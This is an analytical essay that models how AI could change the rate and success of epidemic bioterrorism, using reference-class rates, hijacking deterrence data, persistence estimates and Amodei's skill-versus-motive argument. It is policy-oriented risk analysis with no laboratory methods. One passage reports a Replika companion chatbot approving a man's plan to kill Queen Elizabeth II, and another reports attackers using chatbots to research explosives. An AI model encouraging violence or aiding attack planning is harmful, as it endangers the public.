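The people the GovAI model covers may also be less concerned with sparing their own side. A lone attacker has fewer allies to protect than an organisation does, and in some of the ideologies Torres describes, all of humanity is the enemy. A few attackers might even prefer a virus because nobody has used one before and the shock would be greater.

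### Turning past cases into a rate

Together, the first two premises mean that the willingness rate is low. Righetti estimated this rate using reference classes, which are sets of comparable events whose frequency is better documented. The table shows most of these classes, with their frequencies converted to the same unit.

| Reference class | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Homicides in the United States | 50 to 80 |
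| Airline pilots who crash deliberately | 0.3 |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 |
| Mass shootings in public places only | 0.015 |
| Science graduates who pursued a pathogen (Maryland database) | 0.01 |
| Science graduates resembling Torres's cases | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | 0.0025 |
| Past groups that might have chosen a pandemic agent | 0.002 |
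| Believers in extreme ideologies who would attempt an epidemic | 0.0005 |

The Maryland figure starts from the 13 lone individuals who pursued a pathogen. Righetti assumes half had a degree and divides by about 21 million science graduates over 30 years, which gives roughly one attempt per 100 million graduates a year.

The researcher Rose Hadshar judged whether groups in historical cases would have pursued a pandemic agent if synthetic biology had made one feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda, ISIS and R.I.S.E. Her final count was the equivalent of about 2.5 cases involving science graduates since 1970. Nearly all her evidence comes from organisations, while the GovAI model covers lone attackers.

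The estimate in the last row starts from beliefs instead of incidents. Righetti uses the sizes of online communities and the volume of internet searches to estimate that about 0.2 per cent of American adults might endorse ideas that could justify an epidemic. He assumes that a few per cent of these people hold an extreme version, and that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of the extremists act violently in a given year. He based that range on American jihadists, the American far right and British environmental protesters. He also assumes that 10 to 50 per cent of the resulting attempts would involve a pandemic agent, which gives about one such attempt a decade in the United States.

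That last percentage matters most for the second premise because it is the share of violent extremists who would choose a virus over a gun. Righetti has no data for it and calls it highly uncertain. He treats the whole calculation as a lower bound, partly because some attackers have no coherent ideology.

His main text puts the rate of presidential assassination plots at 0.1 per million, much higher than the rate in the table. This appears to be a slip. He bases the higher rate on 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). But the United States has had about 175 million adults on average since the Second World War, so 32 plots in almost 80 years come to about one per 400 million person-years. His appendix gives this figure, which is about forty times lower than the one in the main text.

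The slip matters because Righetti's central rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the Maryland figure and the mistaken 0.1. After the correction, it exceeds every terrorism or assassination rate in the table. He also writes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings or deliberate crashes by pilots, yet his rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, is about the same as the rate for pilots. He justifies going higher by arguing that the databases probably miss many attempts. The appendix gives a lower overall estimate of one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million, with a range of one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The rates he uses in the model, 0.01 to 0.3 per million, are 10 to 300 times that estimate.

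Other experts disagree even more widely. In his larger survey, Righetti asked what share of people with and without expert training would attempt to create an epidemic weapon in 2026. The central answers were one in 100,000 for those with training and one in 10 million for those without, and the range around each spans a factor of a thousand. Two respondents said one in a thousand, which would mean 150 attempts a year from the world's biology PhDs alone. Righetti calls some answers absurd, suspects that people misread the question, and treats the survey as an upper bound.

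The median range for science graduates from the superforecasters among the model's eleven reviewers was about three times higher than Righetti's. But several of the experts he interviewed described such attempts as plausible "once-in-a-generation" events. If a generation is 25 years, the model's 2.6 attempts a year would amount to 65 per generation.

### Whether know-how holds people back

Many sceptics about bioterrorism give reasons that contradict the third premise. Lentzos and colleagues argue that the skill needed to handle and manipulate pathogens is a greater barrier than obtaining them, and that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple. Righetti reports that technical difficulty is the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism, and that it partly explains why so few people attempt it.

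Jefferson and colleagues likewise stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. Some of it is physical technique, and some exists only in teams whose members have different specialities, which puts lone attackers at a particular disadvantage. They cite a study of undergraduates in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. One student planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work, but dropped the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics. iGEM teams typically have senior academics to guide them and do not need to hide from the police.

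These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could turn a novice into a capable attacker, but they do not show that willing attackers are scarce. Difficulty and lack of motive probably both explain the absence of attacks to some extent. To the extent that difficulty explains it, the absence is weaker evidence that few people want to attack.

A sceptic could repair the argument by changing the third premise to say that AI cannot supply the know-how people lack. Lentzos and colleagues made a similar case in 2024, writing that much, and perhaps all, of the relevant information chatbots offered was already available to anyone good at searching the internet. But this claim is about particular models, and new models can make it false. The revised premise fails for any model that has crossed a novice-uplift threshold, and OpenAI judges that its GPT-6.2 models have done so.

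People who already have the know-how are a better test of the original premise. If ignorance were the only obstacle, some of them should have attacked, but none of Righetti's 89,000 capable people is known to have carried out an epidemic attack.

This group of 89,000 people is too small to prove much. If it has been the same size for ten years, that makes 890,000 person-years without an attack. A standard rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in N trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/N (with 95 per cent confidence). Here that is about 3.4 per million per year, more than ten times Righetti's rate for biology PhDs. If the 981,000 capable people in his main AI scenario were willing at that rate, there would be about three attacks a year. A sceptic who thinks far fewer than 89,000 people are capable has even less evidence of how capable people behave.

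### What the record cannot show

Few attempts could mean that few people want to attack, or that more people want to but think they would fail. Someone who considers making a weapon but gives up because they expect to fail won't appear in a database of attempts. The number of attempts is the number of people with a motive multiplied by the share of them who think their chances are good enough to start, and historical counts don't separate the two.

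The next table applies this to Righetti's 20 million science graduates and his central rate of 0.03 attempts per million a year. Each row splits that rate differently between motive and discouragement.

| Graduates with the motive | Share of them who start | Attempts a year now | Attempts a year if all started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per million | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 per million | 10% | 0.6 | 6 |
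| 3 per million | 1% | 0.6 | 60 |

All three rows are consistent with the same record. The argument from scarce motivation assumes something close to the first row, but anyone who treats the low number of attempts as proof of that row is assuming the third premise without supporting it. The last column is an extreme case, because even with a very capable model, some people with the motive would not make an attempt.

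The rates of other kinds of violence roughly limit how far down the table the true value could be. Shooting strangers takes little expertise, so difficulty stops few of the people who want to do it. There are about 0.08 mass shootings per million American adults a year, four to six times the rate in the rest of the world. It would be surprising if people who wanted to kill millions were much more common than people who shoot into a crowd. This comparison makes the third row look very unlikely and the second doubtful.

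The comparison is loose, however. Someone who wants to end humanity may see no point in killing ten people. A mass shooter can also expect to die or go to prison, while someone who released a virus might hope to escape both.

Righetti's method partly addresses the selection problem. When he and Hadshar judged the historical cases, they asked whether each person or group would have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, so his baseline rate already includes some people whom the difficulty deterred. When he doubles novices' willingness in the AI scenario, he may be counting some of these people twice. Including them in the baseline could also help explain why it implies more attempts than the public record contains. Determining which row is closest to the truth would require evidence of how attempts change when success becomes more likely.

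### A rare motive in a large population

Even if the first two premises are true and the motive is as rare as Righetti suggests in his appendix, at one person in a billion per year, the 220 million people in his model would together start an attempt every four or five years. "Very few people" describes a proportion, and a tiny proportion of a large population can still include someone dangerous.

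A few exceptional attacks can also do most of the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism occurred on 11 September 2001, and that a single Aum Shinrikyo attack caused the vast majority of terrorism injuries in Japan over recent decades. They cite research in which chemical and biological attacks follow a power law, under which an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer. If this is right, large attacks contribute more expected deaths than small ones, even though nearly all attacks are small. The data are sparse and the pattern may not hold for attacks much larger than any so far, but a long run of minor incidents is only weak evidence that the danger is low.

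The argument also supports only the narrow conclusion that AI would add few attackers. None of its premises limits how much AI could help existing attackers. The last table holds the number of attempts fixed and raises only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, from 1 to 11 per cent, as in the GovAI model's main AI scenario. The other values are Righetti's central estimates. The first willingness rate comes from his appendix, the second is his central rate for graduates, and the third is the top of his range for graduates.

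| Willingness per million per year | Attempts a year | Expected deaths a year before AI | Expected deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 26 | 290 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 780 | 8,600 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 7,800 | 86,000 |

Expected deaths rise elevenfold in every row, however scarce the motive, without a single new attacker.

A sceptic can still argue that the result is small, but that argument depends on a willingness rate near the bottom of a very uncertain range. At the lowest rate, science graduates would cause an epidemic about once in 9,000 years even with AI's help, and someone who accepts that rate could reasonably worry more about other dangers. At Righetti's central rate, the same calculation gives about one in 290 years.

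## Whether people attempt more when success becomes likelier

Nobody has measured how many more people would try to start an epidemic if AI gave them a better chance. Criminologists have studied similar decisions, often with a model in which offenders weigh what they stand to gain and lose. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) applies this model to hijackers. In the model, a hijacking becomes more likely when the probability of success times the benefits exceeds the probability of failure times the costs. The model uses the offender's own estimate of these probabilities, which may be wrong.

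### The switching point

Attackers also have alternatives, such as a shooting, a bombing or no attack at all. With these included, a person attempts a biological attack if:

perceived chance of success × value of success − costs > value of the best alternative

"Value" means how much the attacker wants the outcome, and the costs include time, money and the risk of prison. Suppose success is worth 100 units to someone, the project costs 10, and a conventional attack is worth 20 after its own costs. The two options are equal when the project has a 30 per cent chance of success (30% × 100 − 10 = 20). An AI model that raises the chance from 25 to 35 per cent therefore changes this person's decision, but one that raises it from 1 to 11 per cent does not.

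AI could also move the switching point. If it halved the cost of the project to 5 units, a 25 per cent chance of success would be enough. But the same AI might also help with conventional attacks. If it raised the value of those from 20 to 30 and the project still cost 10, the person would need a 40 per cent chance.

Switching points vary widely between people. Someone with no interest in conventional violence would start at 10 per cent in this example, because their best alternative is worth nothing to them. A person who wants an epidemic above all else may have a switching point so low that they would try today, in which case AI would improve only their chance of success. Most people find the idea abhorrent, so no probability of success would persuade them.

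In the GovAI model's main AI scenario, the average science graduate's chance of making and releasing a virus rises from about 0.3 to 2.9 per cent. For an attempt to seem worthwhile at 2.9 per cent, graduates would have to value success about 35 times as much as everything they would give up or risk by trying, including their best alternative. Many people with a weaker motive would still not try if they judged their chances accurately. But a novice whose chatbot answers every question fluently may believe the chance is 50 per cent. Such false confidence would increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed.

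### The elasticity of attempts

The elasticity of attempts, e, measures how strongly the number of attempts across a whole population responds to the success rate. If attempts are proportional to the success rate raised to the power e, successful attacks are proportional to the success rate raised to the power 1 + e, because the number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Doubling the success rate therefore doubles the number of successful attacks if e is 0 and quadruples it if e is 1.

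Righetti does not use an elasticity, but one can be calculated from his numbers. In his estimates, science graduates' attempts double when their laboratory success rate rises elevenfold, which gives an e of about 0.29 (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 11). The table applies other values of e to the same elevenfold rise, starting from his central estimate of 0.6 attempts a year by science graduates.

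| Elasticity | Attempts a year | Successful attacks multiplied by | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 0.29 | 1.2 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 95 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 6.6 | 121 | 3.8% |

Righetti assumes almost the same elasticity for people without a science degree but zero for biology PhDs, so the PhDs' attempts stay the same even though their success rate doubles. An elasticity of 0.29 would raise their attempts by about 22 per cent.

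A single elasticity describes the response only roughly, because it depends on how many people have switching points in the range that AI affects. Suppose 100 people have a motive to attack. Two would try with a 1 per cent chance of success, three more would need 10 per cent, another 25 would need 30 per cent, and the rest would need more. Raising the chance from 1 to 10 per cent increases attempts from two to five, an elasticity of 0.4. Raising it from 10 to 30 per cent increases attempts from five to 30, an elasticity of 1.6. A weak response to today's models would therefore be poor evidence of how people would respond to much better ones.

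### Why risk analysts object to multiplying fixed numbers

American agencies have often assessed terrorism risk with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. These correspond closely to attempts, success rate and harm. Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on the formula can misdirect spending on protection, partly because the terms may be correlated.

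Ignoring the correlation between threat and vulnerability can reverse a ranking of risks. Suppose an airport's scanners work in half of all years, when the threat and the vulnerability are both 10 per cent. In the other half the scanners fail, attackers hear about it, and both figures are 90 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent risk of a successful attack, but the true average risk is 41 per cent. At a second airport, both figures are always 55 per cent, which gives a risk of 30 per cent. The formula therefore ranks the second airport as more dangerous, although the first has the higher risk.

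Attackers can also change their plans in response to a defence. Suppose a group makes ten attacks a year using a method that works 30 per cent of the time, and guards cut that rate to 5 per cent. If the group keeps using the method, its successful attacks fall from 3 a year to 0.5. If it switches to another method that works 25 per cent of the time, they fall only to 2.5.

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this criticism over its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models, and more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. The department had used event trees, which divide an attack into steps and give each step a probability. One chapter of the review,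 the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, says event trees are not enough on their own because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions.

Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his view that such models are practical for antiterrorism work. However, they require assumptions about what attackers want and know, which are hard to check when a potential attacker has never attacked. Other analysts have defended the simpler formula as a useful way to set priorities.

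Despite this objection, multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate is valid as long as both describe the same situation. The result is wrong if the success rate changes but the estimate of attempts dates from before the change. Righetti partly avoids this mistake by adjusting willingness by hand. He points out that someone who expects a year's work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects three months' work and a 20 per cent chance. His model does not formally link willingness to success, but he suggests that future work could.

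### What happened when hijacking became harder

Airline hijacking is one of the few violent crimes for which researchers have measured both the chance of success and the number of attempts. Dugan and colleagues collected data on 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 828 before 1986 in detail. They counted a hijacking as successful, using the US aviation regulator's definition, if the hijackers took control of the plane, reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death on landing. They used a statistical model to estimate how quickly one attempt follows another, allowing for the long-term trend.

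In February 1973 American airports introduced metal detectors and more law enforcement at passenger checkpoints. The estimated chance of success for hijackings from US airports fell from 30 to 5 per cent, and the rate of new attempts fell by about 80 per cent. These two falls imply an elasticity of about 0.9, three times the value in Righetti's scenario. In an earlier study, which Dugan and colleagues summarise, the economist William Landes found a similar drop and estimated that without the changes there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the 11 that happened.

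An elasticity of 0.9 is probably too high. The data include only hijackers who got past the security gate, so the count of attempts leaves out anyone the metal detector stopped. Several policies also took effect within weeks of one another, and some of the fall in attempts may reflect fear of punishment more than a lower chance of success.

Potential hijackers also seem to have responded to measures they could see. The metal detectors and a Cuban law that made hijacking a crime were both highly visible, and fewer people tried to divert planes to Cuba after the law. An earlier tightening of passenger screening, which Dugan and colleagues suspect the public noticed less, did not reduce attempts on flights from the United States. If would-be bioterrorists are similar, the number of attempts will depend on what people believe about AI as well as what it can do.

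The results for terrorists are much less clear. After February 1973, non-terrorist hijackings fell by about 63 per cent and terrorist hijackings by about 47 per cent. The terrorist estimate is based on only 123 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 77 per cent to a rise of 17 per cent. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures did not affect terrorists, but the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. The measures also had no clear effect on terrorists' chance of success, so even if their attempts did not fall at all, this might only mean that hijacking had not become much harder for them.

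### Success that inspires imitators

A higher success rate can also lead to more attempts through imitation. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after a cluster of successful hijackings, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. They also describe a 1986 study by Robert Holden of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, typically about two months later. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to two, and unsuccessful hijackings led to none.

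Imitation alone could make the number of attempts respond strongly to the success rate. If each success leads to two more attempts and 30 per cent of attempts succeed, each attempt leads to 0.6 more on average. Those lead to 0.36 more, and so on, making a total of 2.5 attempts for every one that someone starts independently. At a success rate of 5 per cent, the total is only 1.1. Lowering the success rate from 30 to 5 per cent therefore reduces the number of attempts by more than half, even if nobody calculates their own odds.

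For epidemic terrorism, this process has not begun, because there has been no known success to imitate. Better AI might therefore have little effect on the number of attempts until the first successful attack, and a strong effect afterwards. Imitation might also be weaker than it was for hijacking, because investigators could take years to establish that an outbreak was deliberate, whereas hijackings were reported the same day. But Gaibulloev and Sandler write in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that terrorist groups gain recruits even after failed attacks, if the attacks are visible enough.

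Most of the hijackers deterred by metal detectors wanted money or a flight to another country, and they could see from the news whether others had succeeded. Hijacking also took little skill. A person planning to engineer a virus has a rarer motive and far less information about the odds. The hijackings are good evidence that the chance of success can affect how many people attempt a violent crime, but the elasticity of 0.9 may not apply to bioterrorism.

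### Switching from one method to another

People who give up one method may choose another. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced the number of attackers who seized buildings and took hostages, but led to more assassinations in the long run. According to *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama account of Enders's work, attackers substituted other complex attacks one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

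Their finding that terrorists responded to metal detectors seems to contradict Dugan and colleagues. But the two studies count different attacks over different years, and the estimate from Dugan and colleagues is imprecise enough to allow for a large fall in attacks.

Not all researchers expect a full switch. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) note a long tradition of crime prevention research in which switching is "far from inevitable" and depends on the details of the crime. Protecting one target sometimes also reduces crime against others.

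Gaibulloev and Sandler describe a slower shift between targets. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international terrorists mostly attacked officials. They turned partly to businesses as governments protected officials better, and then to private citizens as businesses improved their security. By 1999, the cumulative number of attacks on private citizens had overtaken the number on officials.

If AI made biological weapons easier, the same switching could happen in reverse. Some people who would otherwise have used a gun or a bomb might try a virus, so biological attempts would rise without any increase in the number of violent people. But switching depends on whether the methods serve the same purpose. Enders and Sandler treat hijackings and kidnappings as substitutes because both can bring a ransom. An epidemic cannot replace a kidnapping as a way to get a ransom, and few mass shooters are likely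 to see months of laboratory work as a substitute for a shooting.

There may also be too few such people for switching to explain the increase in Righetti's scenario. He raises science graduates' willingness by 0.03 per million a year, but the rate of mass shootings outside the United States is only 0.013 to 0.02 per million adults. Even if graduates there were as likely as other adults to become mass shooters, and all of those who did tried a virus instead, the increase would be smaller than Righetti assumes. Most of the extra attempts in his scenario would have to come from other kinds of attacker, or from people who would not otherwise have attacked anyone.

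Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after its biological projects failed. In the choice model, its leaders learned that their chance of success with biology was lower than they had thought, so chemistry became the better option. An AI assistant that solved their technical problems might have kept them working on biology. The case shows that technical difficulty can change which weapon such people use. But Aum's leaders already wanted mass casualties, so it doesn't show whether better odds would turn someone else into an attacker.

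### When easier access brought no rise

Cars and lorries have been available to almost everyone for generations, yet terrorists in Europe and North America rarely drove them into crowds before the mid-2010s. Islamic State then urged its supporters to use vehicles, and in July 2016 a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice. Similar attacks followed in other European cities. Vehicles had not become easier to get or drive, so a change in the success rate cannot explain the timing. Propaganda and imitation are more likely causes. Because driving takes no special skill, the example is weak evidence about people held back by technical difficulty.

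Hijackers' odds of success were almost three times as high on a private plane as on a commercial flight, yet Dugan and colleagues conclude that private planes were no more likely to be targeted. An easier attack attracts more attempts only if it still gives attackers what they want, and private planes may have been less useful to hijackers because they carry few hostages and often cannot fly as far.

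Righetti notes that laboratory methods for making viruses have become simpler since the 1980s and 1990s, and that people can now find far more teaching material. No epidemic attack has followed. This fits a low elasticity, but also the possibility that most people's chances are still below their switching points.

The record of attempts is too short to distinguish between these explanations. If the underlying rate of the 13 lone pathogen cases in the Maryland database had doubled halfway through the period, we would expect about four cases in the first half and nine in the second. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of at least nine cases falling in the second half.

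Suicide prevention provides evidence that restricting a method can reduce total deaths. Suicides in England and Wales fell by roughly a third between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, as natural gas replaced poisonous coal gas in homes. Many people who might have died from the gas did not switch to another method. A common explanation is that suicidal crises are often brief, so even a small obstacle gives them time to pass.

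A biological attack takes months of work, so a brief impulse is unlikely to be enough. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how many people would start. It may be more relevant to how many would finish, because AI that shortened the work would give people less time to change their minds.

### People who give up

Most people who start such a project would probably abandon it. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in at least one month of effort, 32 per cent would last three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. His 90 per cent ranges run from 20 to 60 per cent at three months and from 2 to 30 per cent at a year. He thinks many would stop because easier forms of attack are available.

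In the case studies he used, which covered bomb plots and biological crimes, 46 to 58 per cent of plotters lasted three months, and 5 to 45 per cent lasted a year. The specialists and superforecasters he surveyed expected less persistence, with about 35 per cent lasting three months and 5 per cent lasting a year. As a rough check, he also looked at how soon people give up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Known plots probably make attackers look too persistent, because someone who loses interest after six weeks is seldom noticed. Another study he cites found an average of 1,900 days between a lone attacker's first preparations and their arrest, but much of that time may have involved little work.

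Giving up early greatly lowers the success rate. In Righetti's survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8 per cent after three months' work, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. The table combines these figures with his persistence estimates.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Chance of laboratory success | Contribution to the success rate |
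|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.1 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.3 points |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.6 points |

The total is about 1 per cent, which is the laboratory success rate Righetti uses for science graduates. The 8 per cent who last a year account for more than half of it.

AI could increase the total by speeding up the work. If novices could do in three months what now takes them a year, the laboratory success rate would rise to about 3.7 per cent, even if the same people started and gave up at the same times. AI could also encourage people to continue. If everybody lasted twice as long, the rate would roughly double. People decide each month whether to carry on, and an assistant that solves their latest problem makes the remaining work look shorter.

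If AI helps people persist, this can count as either more attempts or a higher success rate, depending on how an attempt is defined. For example, someone might quit after six months without AI, but work for over a year and succeed with it. Under GovAI's one-month minimum, the project counts as an attempt with or without AI, so AI raises the success rate. If an attempt required a year of work, the project would count only with AI, so AI would add an attempt. Police might notice the change under either definition, because more plots would last long enough to be discovered.

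Righetti's main AI scenario adds the full 10-point gain from a three-month trial to graduates' laboratory success rate, but he estimates that only 32 per cent of real attempts last that long. If AI helped only people who persisted for three months, the overall success rate would rise by about 3 points, from 1 to about 4 per cent, rather than to 11 per cent. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a science graduate would then be about 0.26 per cent, compared with 0.69 per cent in his scenario. Adding the full 10 points would be reasonable if AI also kept people from giving up or let many of them succeed sooner.

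### When AI supplies the motive

AI might also make people want to attack, or strengthen a wish they already have. In the choice model, this raises the value of success instead of its probability. Righetti mentions two possibilities that he leaves out of his calculations: AI could make bioterrorism a more prominent idea, and it could make people more determined to continue. The first could happen without anyone talking to a chatbot. He suggests that heavy media coverage of a newly discovered virus might prompt several attempts at once, and coverage of what AI can do might have a similar effect.

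This differs from the increase in willingness in his AI scenario, which comes from people learning that they have a better chance of success. If AI only made biological attacks more likely to succeed, biological attempts would rise while other kinds of attack stayed level or fell. If AI made people more violent in general, which even a model with no biological knowledge could do, shootings and bombings would probably increase as well.

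In at least one documented case, a chatbot encouraged an attacker. On Christmas Day 2021, a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the app Replika, which had responded approvingly to his plan. He had earlier applied for military posts that might have brought him close to the royal family, which suggests that his intention predated these conversations. The chatbot probably did not create his motive, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

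### Attackers who have used chatbots

Attackers have also used chatbots to ask technical questions. On 1 January 2025 a serving US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings against illegal activity. He had more relevant training than most people and could probably have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

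In May 2025 a man who believed that people should not have children bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors said he also had help from another man with similar beliefs, who had sent him large quantities of chemicals. The case is relevant to epidemic terrorism because the bomber was hostile to human life. Righetti notes that some people with such ideologies have already experimented with AI.

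Both men seem to have decided to attack for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Each would probably have attempted some kind of attack without it, although it may have affected the method or timing. Neither tried to make a biological weapon, so we can learn little from their cases about how a much higher chance of success would affect attempts to start an epidemic.

Such cases will become harder to interpret as more people use chatbots routinely, because an attacker's chat history will be no more surprising than a list of internet searches. The timing of the chats would be more informative. If someone had been stuck for months and resumed work after an AI system solved the problem, the system probably helped them persist. If they had shown no interest in biological weapons until they learned what the system could do, that would suggest AI had led to an attempt that would not otherwise have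 happened.

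## How technical skill and motive are related

AI gives the most help to people who could not have built a biological weapon before, so its effect on the risk depends on how many of those people want one. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions if given the chance. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 on average among 200,000 biology PhDs.

If each of these people made one attempt, the experts would carry out more successful attacks than the novices only if an expert were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed (300 ÷ 0.2). In Righetti's central estimates, a biology PhD is about 500 times as likely to succeed as someone without a science degree. On these figures, novices would carry out more successful attacks than experts even without AI.

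This result assumes that experts and novices are equally willing. Righetti instead assumes that PhDs are 30 times as willing as people without a science degree. The example would then have six willing experts, who would be the greater danger if their success rate were more than 50 times the novices' rate. If it were 500 times the novices' rate, the experts would carry out ten times as many successful attacks as the novices.

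The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument, quoted in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, one of a series of posts critical of leading estimates of existential risk. He worries that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. But the number of willing people grows as fast as the pool only if the newcomers are as willing as those already in it.

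### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people whom AI makes newly capable of an attack would be more willing to carry one out than people who were already capable. He writes that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and that the two "may even be negatively correlated", meaning that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a PhD, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill or the discipline.

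If this is right, society has been safer than we would expect from the number of angry people. Amodei fears that AI "will break the correlation" by giving the loner the ability of a PhD virologist. He thinks there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

Amodei acknowledges exceptions, such as Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Another is Aum Shinrikyo, though the cult did not depend on one person having both skill and motive. Amodei calls Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, its leader, but Shoko Asahara led the cult and Endo worked on its biological weapons. An organisation can combine one member's motive with another's skill, and AI might let a loner with the motive gain the skill without recruiting anyone.

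Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict a negative correlation between skill and motive. Amodei replies that those who succeed at a difficult attack must be skilled, whatever the other would-be attackers are like. If 95 unskilled people each had a 0.1 per cent chance of success and five skilled people each had a 20 per cent chance, the skilled 5 per cent would carry out more than 90 per cent of the successful attacks. Famous attackers are therefore poor evidence about who wants to attack.

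Amodei's evidence is also limited. He describes a typical expert and a typical loner but gives no data on how often either has the motive. He points out that school shootings take little ability and attract people with little ability. This shows that some unskilled people want to kill, but not that they would choose a virus.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that disturbed people might not use AI's help. They could infect themselves, a virus does not suit the military fantasies many of them have, and months of work may take more patience than they have. AI would have to supply some of the discipline as well as the skill. He also observes that mass murder follows fashions, and that serial killing gave way to mass shootings without any change in technology. This suggests that what is possible may only weakly affect which method people choose.

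He nevertheless calls the loners' lack of patience "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the 11 September hijackers have put much time and effort into their plots. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk is serious across millions of people over a few years.

### Why the GovAI model makes experts more willing

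Righetti assumes the opposite, giving biology PhDs ten times the yearly willingness of science graduates. He reasons that biologists are more likely to know that an epidemic weapon is an option, and that people who expect to succeed have more reason to start. His example is Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory and the FBI's suspect in the 2001 letter attacks.

Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. If so, his profession gave him a motive as well as the means. But he already worked with anthrax, so his case is little evidence about who would engineer a contagious virus. One suspect who never stood trial is also weak support for a tenfold difference.

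The specialists and superforecasters in Righetti's survey assumed an even larger gap. Their central answers implied that people with expert training are 100 times as likely to attempt an epidemic weapon as people without it. They were judging an event that nobody has observed.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that few experts want to attack, but it does not show whether experts are more or less willing to do so than other people.

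The two views partly differ in subject, since Amodei describes who wants to kill, while Righetti's willingness rate measures how many people start an attempt. Novices could have the motive more often than experts but start less often because they expect to fail. Suppose 0.3 PhDs per million have the motive and all of them start within the year, while 0.6 graduates per million have it and one in 20 of them starts. Graduates are then twice as likely to have the motive, but PhDs are ten times as likely to start an attempt.

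In that case, giving graduates a realistic chance of success could lead to many more attempts. But the figure of 0.6 per million is invented. If Amodei is right that experts are less likely to have the motive, Righetti's rate for PhDs may also be too high.

### How much the pattern changes the risk

The next table keeps the total at 2.6 attempts a year, as in Righetti's baseline, and changes only who makes them. In the first row, PhDs are ten times as willing as science graduates and 30 times as willing as everyone else. In the last row, science graduates are ten times as willing as PhDs, and everyone else is 30 times as willing as PhDs. The figures are yearly chances of an epidemic, calculated from Righetti's central estimates.

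| Who is most willing | Today's success rates | Success rates in the main AI scenario | Everyone as able as today's PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.16% | 0.69% | 7% |
| All groups equally | 0.03% | 0.27% | 7% |
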